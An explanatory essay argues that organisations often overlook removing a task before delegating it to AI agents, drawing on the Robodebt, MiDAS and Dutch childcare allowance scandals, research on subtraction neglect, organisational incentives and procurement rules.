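Removal is the safest choice when the task prevents little or no harm, or when the company can get rid of whatever made the task necessary. Removal is also safer if the company can restart the task quickly, because estimates of how much harm a task prevents are often wrong.

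Delegation is safest when the task prevents real harm, the agent performs at least as well as people in a realistic test, and its mistakes are easy to detect and undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which isn't. The agent should also have no more access than the task requires.

Human work is safest when a mistake would be severe and irreversible and nobody can cheaply verify the agent's decision. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, monitoring an agent closely enough for such work can cost more than having a person do it. Many tasks can be split so that a person makes these decisions and an agent does the rest. For example, an agent could read 10,000 payments and flag the odd ones, while a person checks the flagged payments and a random sample of the others, then decides which payments to release.

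## What happened when governments automated processes they could have dropped or changed?

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and demanded money from many who owed nothing or far less than they were asked to pay. All three governments later had to repay people. Each could have dropped or changed a rule that caused many of the mistaken demands.

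None of the systems was an AI agent. Two applied fixed rules that people had written, and only the Dutch one used *machine learning*, meaning it learned from past cases how to score new ones.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare allowance, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of software | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
| What the software decided | Whether a person owed money, and how much | Whether a person had committed fraud | Which applications staff should check |
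| Main bad rule | Spreading yearly income evenly over fortnights | Spreading quarterly wages evenly over weeks, and treating silence as guilt | Reclaiming a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall |

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. Staff then reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detail.

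According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the government approved a plan in 2015 to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, mostly without involving an officer. Software compared the employer's figures with the recipient's, and the recipient had to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't provide better figures, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. After September 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files it used to review in a year.

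An invented example shows how averaging creates a debt. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July, when the Australian tax year begins, to December. She then stops work to study and receives a benefit of A$450 a fortnight from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns over A$400 in a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
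|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$450 |
| Benefit she should get if the average were true | None | A$150 |

The software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,900 in total. The department also added a 10% penalty, so she would get a bill for A$4,290 when she owed nothing.

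Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had been in much the same position, having worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. Averaging can also hide a real debt. If someone concealed high earnings during a short spell on benefits, the average would spread most of those earnings over months when they weren't claiming.

The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but few benefit recipients have them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the department's data for the commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The figure was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% for parenting payments.

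Recipients also found it hard to prove the software wrong. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In its 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so it could have expected to average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and newspapers reported the suicide of a young man who had received a demand.

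The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the government had been warned repeatedly about its legality. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of calculating payments wouldn't change. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018, outside solicitors drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled Amato's case.

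The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected to save A$4.7 billion but, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, it saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the latest compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for recipients, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Lawyers expect to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

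The cheapest alternative was probably to leave most of the discrepancies alone. The commission thought the 20,000 reviews a year had already found most of the overpaid money, because staff had picked the files with the largest discrepancies. The government, however, assumed that the hundreds of thousands of remaining discrepancies were debts.

It could also have changed the reporting rule that caused many honest mistakes. Until December 2020, recipients had to report what they had earned in a fortnight, even if their employer hadn't paid them yet. They now report what their employer paid them in that fortnight, and the agency can fill in much of this from payroll data. Recipients no longer have to work out their pay from their shifts, and there should be fewer discrepancies to investigate.

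### Australia stops pursuing small debts

In 2025, a later Australian government decided to stop collecting many small debts. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system* announced that the department would increase its waiver limit for accidental debts to A$250, because recovering such a debt often costs more than the debt is worth. The department expected to waive, or no longer need to raise, about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26.

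The new limit took effect on 20 March 2026 and rises with prices every July, according to the department's guide, *1.1.S.185 Small debt waiver threshold*. Reports give the previous limit as either A$50 or A$200, and both figures appear in the older rule, which the department still shows in *6.7.3.60 Waiver of a small debt*. The limit was A$50 if the department could deduct the debt from the person's benefit and A$200 if it couldn't. In practice, the higher limit applied to people who had left benefits.

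The calculation behind a waiver is simple. Suppose it costs A$150 to pursue a debt and the government recovers 60% of what it pursues. A debt of A$250 then brings in A$150 on average, so anything smaller loses money. (Both numbers are invented.)

ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Wasted Money Chasing Small Overpayments, Watchdog Finds* (2026) reports a loss of this kind. Auditors estimated that the US Social Security Administration spent $4.6 million to recover nearly 16,000 small overpayments worth about $2.6 million, an average of around $290 to recover each $160 debt. They based the estimate on a sample of 250 small overpayments and judged collection not worth the cost in only 50 of them, so many small debts may still be worth collecting.

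A waiver saves recipients' time as well as the government's, so automation may weaken the case for one less than the government's savings suggest. If software cut the government's cost of pursuing a debt from A$150 to A$5 in the invented example, the government would gain by chasing anything above about A$8. But Robodebt's cost per case was low partly because recipients did the officer's work. If a recipient spends three hours looking for old payslips and values an hour at A$25, the full cost, including the government's A$5, is A$80, and a debt of less than about A$133 isn't worth chasing.

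For family payments, the department's guide *7.3.2.30 Waiving a small debt* requires the agency to waive a debt that is, or is likely to be, below the limit. Staff can therefore skip calculating the exact debt as well as collecting it. The agency can still act on suspected fraud. A larger debt doesn't qualify merely because someone has paid it down to A$249, so people have little to gain by splitting up their repayments.

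The government announced the waiver together with compensation for *income apportionment*, a different practice from Robodebt. Apportionment spread the pay on an actual payslip evenly over the days it covered when those days didn't line up with the fortnight used to calculate the benefit. If a payslip for A$1,400 covered ten days in one benefit fortnight and four in the next, apportionment assigned A$1,000 to the first and A$400 to the second. This was wrong if the person worked every shift in the first week of the pay period, because they then earned all A$1,400 in the first fortnight.

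Australia used this method from the early 1990s until 2020, mostly before Robodebt existed. The method was also invalid, but it usually changed a debt only slightly, and up to a third of those affected ended up with a smaller debt. People with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 can apply for up to A$600. Brown's *Relief at hand for unlawful social service debt victims* describes the A$250 waiver as relief for these people, but the department announced the waiver and the payments as separate measures, and the waiver applies to small accidental debts generally.

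### MiDAS in Michigan

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency used to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent questionnaires to people whose figures didn't match. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If someone didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. They could then have to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount.

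Some of the findings rested on the same mistake as Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system averaged them across the weeks. If a man earned $6,500 and lost his job halfway through a 13-week quarter, the average came to $500 a week for the whole quarter. When he truthfully claimed benefits for the second half, he appeared to be hiding a job. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also cites records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people based on incomplete information.

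The 93% in that headline, the figure people usually quote, comes from an early review in which the state withdrew 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings. The final review is better because it covered nearly three times as many cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
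|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

These error rates apply to findings of fraud, not of overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The software was much better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, which can't be determined from a mismatch between two numbers.

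Averaging was a bigger problem in the cases that an investigator had seen. In an interim update on those cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of its reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have cheated.

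The agency ended automated fraud decisions in August 2015. It later refunded more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Those sums don't include the effects on people who lost wages or tax refunds while they waited. Michigan also had a financial reason not to examine those decisions closely. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the penalties and interest in the agency's fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used $10 million of the fund to help balance the state budget.

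Michigan responded by giving the fraud decision back to trained staff, which reversed the automation but kept the task. It could have eliminated most of these decisions by treating overpayments as ordinary debts unless there was separate evidence of deceit. The state would still have recovered the overpayments, but without the penalties. It could also have dropped the averaging rule, but employers would then have had the extra work of providing weekly figures.

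### The Dutch childcare allowance

Dutch parents pay their childcare provider and receive a state allowance towards the bill. The allowance depends on their income, their hours of childcare and whether they work or study. Because nobody knows a family's yearly income in advance, the state pays an estimated amount and corrects it afterwards. A parent who earns more than expected, or uses less childcare, has to pay back some of the allowance.

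From 2013, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. It trained the model on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and staff examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

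A high score led only to a check. Most of the damage came from what happened next, under rules set by people. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000, and she must pay the other €2,000. If she can prove that she paid only €1,500 of her share, a proportionate correction would be a few hundred euros. The tax authority instead demanded the full €10,000. It also refused normal repayment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and it applied that label very freely.

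Staff also chose many of the victims without the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents at one agency before finding out whether those parents had done anything wrong. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It has recognised around 40,000, so the minimum payments come to about €1.2 billion. Further compensation and the cost of assessing claims have added billions more.

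A better risk model wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a parent it correctly flagged could lose €10,000 over a missing €500. The Dutch government now wants to abolish the allowance. Ministers wrote in *Kinderopvang* (2026), an April letter to parliament, that the uncertainty built into the advance payments had made the scandal possible, and that parents still receive repayment demands. From 1 January 2029, the state would pay a subsidy directly to childcare providers, at the same high rate for working parents of every income. The rate would be 96%, according to the government's previous letter, *Kinderopvang* (2025).

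| Task | Current allowance | Planned subsidy | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the family's income | Parents do it | Nobody does it | Eliminated |
| Correcting the year's payments with parents | The state does it | Nobody does it | Eliminated |
| Checking that parents work | The state can reclaim past payments | The state checks before it pays, and changes affect only future payments | Kept, with less risk to parents |
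| Reporting changes in childcare hours | Parents do it | Providers do it | Moved |
| Accounting for the subsidy | Not needed | Providers do it | Added |

Paying providers directly wouldn't simplify much by itself. In 2017 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, reviewed an earlier bill to do this and said the system would become less complex only if the government gave up some of the tests for income and work. The government withdrew that bill. The new one drops the income test but keeps the work test, so it removes one of the two main causes of complexity.

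The income test has faults, but it directs money to people who need it, and removing the test is expensive. The Raad van State's *Advies over de Wet financiering kinderopvang* (2026), the Council of State's opinion on the new bill, estimates that demand for childcare will rise by 23% and that total spending will be about €9 billion a year. The market is already short of staff. If prices and waiting lists rise, parents with low incomes could find it harder to get a place, while parents with high incomes get a larger subsidy than before.

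The council supports direct funding because it would end repayment demands to parents and be simpler to run. But in the opinion it published on 9 November 2026, it advised the government to reconsider the work test, explain what it would do if there weren't enough places, and talk to the European Commission about state aid rules. It also asked for more attention to fraud and waste, since a provider's claims for hours it never agreed with parents could cost far more than one parent's mistake. And it questioned whether a year is long enough to test the new system and change the law if the tests go badly.

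The government hasn't yet sent the bill to the lower house, although a year ago it expected to send it by September 2026. It has been raising the current allowance in steps so that demand doesn't jump in 2029. In September it decided to raise the allowance by less than planned in 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Kinderopvangtoeslag stijgt volgend jaar minder hard* (2026) reports that this will save €350 million. If the 2029 date doesn't change, a larger increase will be left for later. Dutch governments have been trying to abolish the allowance for more than ten years, whereas Robodebt went from a proposal to ministers to the Australian budget in about three months.

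### How much was automation to blame?

People had applied bad rules by hand in all three places. In Australia's manual version of Robodebt in 2015, staff raised debts from the same yearly figures when nobody replied. Dutch officials stopped allowances without using a risk score. Michigan later reversed 44% of its investigators' findings, so involving a person didn't correct a rule that the person also followed. Judges also reversed or changed the Michigan agency's decision in 41% of all appeals in the year to September 2016, although people presumably appeal when they have a good case.

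In Michigan, the error rate was 85% in cases the system decided itself and 44% in cases it referred to investigators. The investigators may have prevented errors, but the referred cases could also have involved stronger evidence of fraud.

Automation clearly increased the number of debts the Australian department could raise. An officer who had to phone an employer about every file couldn't have raised a hundred thousand doubtful debts in a few months. An officer might also have noticed that a student hadn't been working at the time, as Amato did when she saw how the department had calculated her debt. The department treated such conversations as a cost, but they protected people from wrong debts. When the software removed those conversations, the number of wrong debts grew enormously.

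Officials who ignored legal advice about averaging are unlikely to have welcomed advice to drop the reviews. In Australia, at least, officials asked questions before they automated and then hid or overlooked the answers, so a failure to ask doesn't fully explain what went wrong. A lawful rule would have prevented much of the harm even with the same software. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended consistent laws on automation, a clear way to challenge a decision, and published rules that outside experts can examine, but not an end to automated decisions.

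Eliminating every check would have left real overpayments undetected. Most of the Michigan claimants whose fraud findings the state reversed had still received too much money. If governments stopped looking for overpayments entirely, some people would learn that they could claim benefits while working, and the losses would grow. It would have been better to remove particular parts of the checks, such as Robodebt's pursuit of the smallest discrepancies and Michigan's automatic judgement of guilt.

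These cases also can't show how often government automation fails, because lawsuits and public inquiries follow when a system wrongly accuses thousands of people, not when it pays the right amount.

### Tax returns that are already filled in

Pre-filled tax returns are probably the best-known public system that requires little or no action from the people who use it. Denmark introduced them in the 1980s. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax authority, which calculates the tax and shows people the result. Most people with ordinary jobs only have to check it, and if they do nothing, the calculation stands.

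The Australian Taxation Office also fills in tax returns, using the same yearly figures from employers that Robodebt used. They cause little trouble there because income tax depends on total income for the year, however it was spread across the months. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so Robodebt needed information that the yearly figures didn't contain. Like Robodebt, the Danish authority treats a lack of reply as agreement, but it has good evidence for its figure before it asks.

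Pre-filling may also reduce the need to investigate taxpayers afterwards. In a 2011 paper, Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied audits of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and found that people evaded tax on only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported, but on around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. This suggests that collecting accurate information at the start can make much later investigation unnecessary. It doesn't isolate the effect of pre-filling, since a person who knows that the authority has the figure would be foolish to enter a different one, even on a blank form.

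A taxpayer who trusts a pre-filled form may accept an employer's mistake or miss a deduction that the tax authority doesn't know about. Pre-filling also works badly for people with complicated affairs. Lucas Goodman, Katherine Lim, Bruce Sacerdote and Andrew Whitten estimated that the US government could accurately pre-fill between 41% and 48% of tax returns from information it already had. Everyone else would have to correct the form, and some might not notice that they needed to.

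A pre-filled return is still a small task, but most British employees don't file a return. Their employers deduct tax from each payment using a running total for the year, so by the last payday employees have usually paid about the right amount. Employers do more work under this system, and the tax authority still has to correct some people's tax afterwards, but millions of people have no form to fill in or check.

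## Why do organisations rarely consider removing a task?

Organisations seem to overlook removing tasks for two main reasons. People who are asked to improve something tend to think of additions first, and a manager who ends a task takes a personal risk for a saving that mostly goes to someone else. Experiments support the first reason fairly well, although most involve puzzles rather than office work. The evidence for the second is more scattered.

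### How rare is it?

Hardly anyone has counted how often organisations consider removing work. The nearest thing to a count comes from an American university whose incoming president asked for ideas on how to improve it. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz (2021) looked at 651 suggestions that either added or removed something, and found that only 70 (11%) removed something.

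That figure doesn't show how many removals would have been good ideas. Perhaps the university had little worth dropping, or perhaps people assumed that a new president wanted new projects.

Specialists in process redesign do consider removing tasks. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) reports that eliminating an activity is among the ten most used of 29 standard redesign techniques. *Best practices in business process redesign* (Limam Mansar and Reijers, 2007) describes a survey of experienced practitioners in Britain and the Netherlands, conducted in 2003 and 2004, which found that they used the top ten extensively. The survey is old, and its respondents were the people most likely to have heard of elimination, but "rarely" is clearly too strong for them. The claim is more plausible for ordinary managers who have a task to get done and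 a budget for AI, though nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

### Subtraction neglect

People tend to overlook improvements that take something away, which psychologists call *subtraction neglect*. Adams and colleagues asked people to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical, either by adding squares to the emptier side or by removing them from the fuller side, which took the same number of clicks. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 73 of 94 people added squares, 18 removed them and three kept the number the same. People also mostly added when they changed essays, travel plans and Lego structures. They were readier to remove something that obviously didn't belong, such as chocolate in a grilled cheese sandwich, but a report that nobody reads is much harder to spot.

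These results could mean that people never thought of removing anything, or that they thought of it and preferred to add. Adams and colleagues then tested this in eight experiments, using problems where people had a good reason to choose removal if they thought of it. In one, they offered 197 passers-by a dollar to strengthen a Lego roof that rested on a single block in one corner. Adding three blocks would work, but each cost ten cents. If people removed the single block instead, the roof sat flat on the layer below and they kept the whole dollar.

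Only 40 of 98 people removed the block, but 60 of 99 did when the experimenter mentioned that removing pieces was free. Adams says in UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that when the researchers quizzed people in both groups, they already knew removal was free. The reminder therefore seems to have worked by bringing removal to mind.

A similar reminder helped when people listed ways to improve a miniature golf hole. The share who suggested removing at least one thing rose from 21% to 48%. When the researchers asked for ways to make the hole worse, the reminder raised the share from 28% to 50%, so people don't overlook removal simply because they believe more is better. People also found fewer removals when they had a second task to do at the same time, as most managers do, though the difference was small (an average of 2.45 out of four puzzles instead of 2.76).

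The basic finding has been replicated at least once. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, records that Fillon and colleagues (2022) collected 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. About 20% of the ideas were subtractive, a higher share than at the university but still a minority.

Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, think the effect is partly a product of how Adams and colleagues set up their tasks. They point out that the instructions said "add or subtract" and never "subtract or add". They also suspect that a figurine in front of the Lego structure drew attention away from the block at the back.

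Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, corrected for both problems and got mixed results. On the neutral grid patterns, adults showed no preference for adding. On the Lego task, a preference appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Swedish adults removed more than Americans did, and Swedish children aged nine and ten added more than adults on the grids.

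The study was small, with 58 adults and 58 children, and all of them were told that they could take pieces away. Much the same reminder had made people overlook removal less often in the original experiments. The study is therefore weak evidence against the claim that people overlook removal when nobody mentions it. It's better evidence that the size of the effect depends on the problem and on who is solving it.

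Training people to notice the bias might help, but the evidence is thin. In *Subtract to solve*, Neroni (2025) gave some Italian students practice on puzzles that rewarded removal, and gave others a test that measured their preference for adding. On a later puzzle, 37% of the first group and 45% of the second mostly added, compared with 55% of students who had done neither. The study had only 59 students, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

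### Does AI suggest removing things?

A manager may ask an AI model how to improve a process, and a model trained on human writing could share people's habit of adding rather than removing. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, tested this on models that are now old. They described two Lego towers, one five bricks high and one four, and asked how to make them equal with the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98% of the time.

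The Llama result shows that the preference varied between models and tasks, since the same model favoured addition when asked to choose an arithmetic operation. Either answer levels the towers, so adding a brick wasn't a mistake. The researchers also told every model to imagine being "a regular person" in a scientific study, so the answers may partly reflect predictions of how people would behave.

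Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the models companies use in 2026. Newer studies mostly show that models can handle removing a task once someone has listed it as an option. Kumar, Zhao and Dobariya (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization*, gave OpenAI's o3 a mortgage approval process and six possible changes, three of which allowed skipping a task for a fee. When asked for the fastest route to an approved loan, o3 correctly cut the minimum time from 105 units to 65 by skipping the applicant's pre-qualification and both of the approvals that follow underwriting, for $175 in fees. The question was only about time and fees, and a bank would also want to know what problems the two approvals catch before it dropped them.

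Sai and colleagues built a system that can propose removing steps from a process. Software picks out steps that most cases skip, and GPT-5.5 then judges whether each is redundant or a mandatory check. Using records from two real processes, the system proposed removing a phone call about offers in one process and a step for handling leads in the other.

In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles in the UK Civil Service. The model replaced 12% of the original tasks, and two-thirds of the replacements explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. Where the redesign freed up time, it freed an average of 2.7 hours a week, which the model filled mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers and writing regular summaries.

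The researchers had told the model to replace every task it took away and to fill any spare time, which ruled out the answer that a role needed less work. This is therefore weaker evidence of addition bias than it looks. The model was free to choose what to add, though, and it added the kind of work that organisations later find nobody reads. A manager who wants suggestions for removing tasks probably needs to ask for them explicitly, which takes one sentence.

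### Reasons inside the organisation

Even for someone who has thought of it, removing a task is harder than removing a Lego brick, because someone may own the task or lose their job when it goes.

Often nobody remembers why a task exists. At Tesla, two departments each believed that the other had asked for the fibreglass mats. Organisations tend to create a rule after something goes wrong, and the rule stays after the people who remember why have left. Checks can build up this way even if nobody wants so many. If a company adds ten checks a year and each existing check has a 2% chance of ending in any year, the number of checks will climb towards 500, the point at which ten end each year. If the chance were 4%, the number would level off at 250.

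In a 1998 study, Martin Schulz found that a large American university created new rules more slowly in areas that already had many, perhaps because existing rules already covered most of the problems that came up. This is somewhat reassuring, since it counts against the popular idea that rules lead to more rules. But the total keeps growing for as long as an organisation creates rules faster than it drops them.

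The authority to end a task often belongs to someone who doesn't do the work. Hammer's insurance company had this problem with its regional reports, and the US Congress has it on a much larger scale. In 2014 the Washington Post reported that Congress expected more than 4,000 reports that year from federal agencies and other bodies, including one about enforcing a ban on dog and cat fur. An agency can't drop a report that the law requires, even if it's sure nobody reads it. In November 2014 Congress passed an act to end or reduce some of the reports, but it covered only dozens.

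Blame makes removing a task riskier for a manager than for the company. Suppose a check costs $50,000 a year and prevents a $1 million loss once every 50 years on average. It prevents $20,000 of losses in an average year, so the company would be $30,000 a year better off without it. The manager who drops it might get some credit for the saving, but would be blamed if the loss happened the following year. Giving the check to an AI agent is safer for the manager, even if the agent is bad at it, because the company can still say it had a check.

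Psychologists have found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. In a 1991 experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player wants his rival to eat a dish that will make him ill. He either recommends the dish or says nothing while the rival orders it. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, although the player wanted the same result both times. A replication with 313 people, published in 2020, found the same pattern. Managers may likewise be judged more harshly for harm caused by ending a check than for harm caused by leaving a useless one in place, because ending a check is an action. But this is only indirect evidence about offices, since the tennis player meant to do harm and the manager doesn't.

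Organisations also tend to reward managers with larger budgets and higher status for doing more. Hal Arkes, a researcher on decision-making, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while "subtraction has serious downsides". Some widely used job evaluation systems, which help set pay, give a job more points if it affects a larger budget. A manager who ends half of a department's work may therefore have their own job graded lower.

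An office may not get to keep what it saves, either. Many US federal budgets expire at the end of the financial year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that federal spending on contracts in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that IT projects bought in that week were of lower quality. Offices that spend money on worse projects rather than lose it have little reason to look for tasks to drop. (Purchasing rules can add a further tilt towards automation.)

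AI targets may now also discourage teams from considering whether to remove a task. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, told teams that before asking for more staff they had to show why AI couldn't do the work. He also said AI use would count in performance reviews. A team could meet both demands without asking whether anyone needed the work. But a company can both promote AI and remove work. Two years earlier, Shopify had deleted recurring meetings of more than two people from its calendars.

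Measuring hours saved by AI causes a similar problem. In a UK government trial of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Such a figure is useful for deciding whether to buy the software, but it is a poor target. If a monthly report takes eight hours and an agent reduces that to one hour of checking, the manager can claim seven hours saved by AI. Stopping the report would save all eight hours, but the manager couldn't count any of them as saved by AI.

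Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and their importance probably varies a lot between organisations. A small firm whose owner does the paperwork has few of these problems, since the owner loses time to a useless form and can stop filling it in.

### What studies of automation leave out

Managers who look to research for tasks to automate will find little about tasks to drop. Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from Civil Service job adverts and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. They sorted roles into four groups by the average score of each role's tasks and how much those scores varied. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) takes a similar approach to tasks worldwide, using two language models to rate how far an agent could take over each of 18,796 tasks from a US government database.

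| Study | What it sorts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ledingham and colleagues | Roles | Displacement, augmentation, concentrated, insulated |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Tasks | No meaningful role for AI, augmentation, partial delegation, full delegation |
| Sai and colleagues | Possible changes to a process | Elimination and six others, such as reordering steps or doing them in parallel |

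Neither of the first two studies has a category for work that doesn't need to be done. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also record four barriers to full delegation: a task may need a physical presence, a legally accountable person, personal trust, or access that an agent wouldn't normally have. Producing a sales report that nobody reads involves none of these barriers, so it would probably be rated suitable for full delegation.

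Of the two studies, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's comes closer to measuring whether a task is needed, because it gives more weight to tasks that workers in the occupation rated as important. An unimportant task counts for less in the occupation's score, but the index still treats it as work to delegate. Workers may also be reluctant to tell a survey that part of their own job is pointless.

Two estimates of AI's potential include any useless work at its full share of time or pay, and nobody knows how large that share is. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents could at least partly take over 35.2% of the time the world's workers spend on tasks, and could fully take over 2.5%. Ledingham and colleagues put the "technical opportunity" in the Civil Service at about £7.5 billion of a £21.1 billion salary bill, but stress that this isn't a forecast of savings.

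A study of what AI can do may reasonably leave out whether people need the work. Researchers might learn from a job advert that an employee writes a monthly report, but not whether anyone opens it. To find out, they would have to ask the people who receive the work, which is far slower than having a model rate millions of adverts. The omission matters when a manager treats the study's results as a complete list of options.

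Even Sai and colleagues' system, which has a category for elimination, can miss useless work. It looks for steps skipped in more than half of cases, so it would miss a pointless report that staff produce every month.

### When leaving a task alone is sensible

It may sometimes be prudent not to consider removing a task, particularly when nobody knows what it is for. This is the argument behind Chesterton's fence, the advice not to take down a fence until you know why somebody put it up. Adams and colleagues also suggest that considering additions first may often serve people well, partly because designers have usually removed the obviously bad parts of a thing before anyone else sees it. A task that has survived several rounds of cost-cutting might likewise have a purpose that isn't written down.

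This caution can be justified when a wrong removal would lose much more than a right one would save. Suppose removing a useless check would save a company $10,000 a year, while removing a protective one would cost it $80,000 a year overall. Removing a check of unknown purpose would then save money on average only if the check is at least 89% likely to be useless. At even odds, removing it would lose an average of $35,000 a year.

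But that is a reason to keep the check for now, not a reason never to consider removing it. With even chances, settling the question would be worth $5,000 a year on average, much more than the cost of a few phone calls, because half the time the company could then save $10,000 a year.

Not knowing what a task is for is also a reason to be careful about automating it. An AI agent can reproduce a task's visible output but lose what made the task useful, much as Robodebt did when it removed officers' phone calls.

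## Do procurement rules favour automation over removal?

Procurement rules probably favour automation over removal, mainly because they take effect after an organisation has decided to buy something. To counter this, American law has since 1996 required federal agencies to revise their processes, where appropriate, before spending heavily on technology. Agencies have often skipped that step, and nobody seems to have measured how much the purchasing rules contribute to this.

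### How removal drops out of a purchase

Suppose a licensing office makes 15,000 small businesses file a form every quarter to confirm their address and owner. Staff type the 60,000 forms a year into a database, which costs $5 a form. The office could buy an AI agent for $60,000 a year plus $2 a form, or it could ask for the form only once a year.

| Forms a year | Yearly cost if staff process them | Yearly cost if an AI agent does |
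|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| 15,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 |

With quarterly forms, the agent saves $120,000 a year, which makes a good business case. Switching to an annual form saves $225,000 without any purchase, and the agent would then cost more than the staff. If the office signs the contract first and changes the rule later, it will have bought an agent it doesn't need. (This assumes that nobody benefits from having the addresses every quarter.)

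Whether the office notices the better option depends on how the need is described. Someone who asks for "a system to process 60,000 forms a year" assumes that the office will keep all 60,000, while a request for "up-to-date addresses for 15,000 businesses" leaves the number of forms open.

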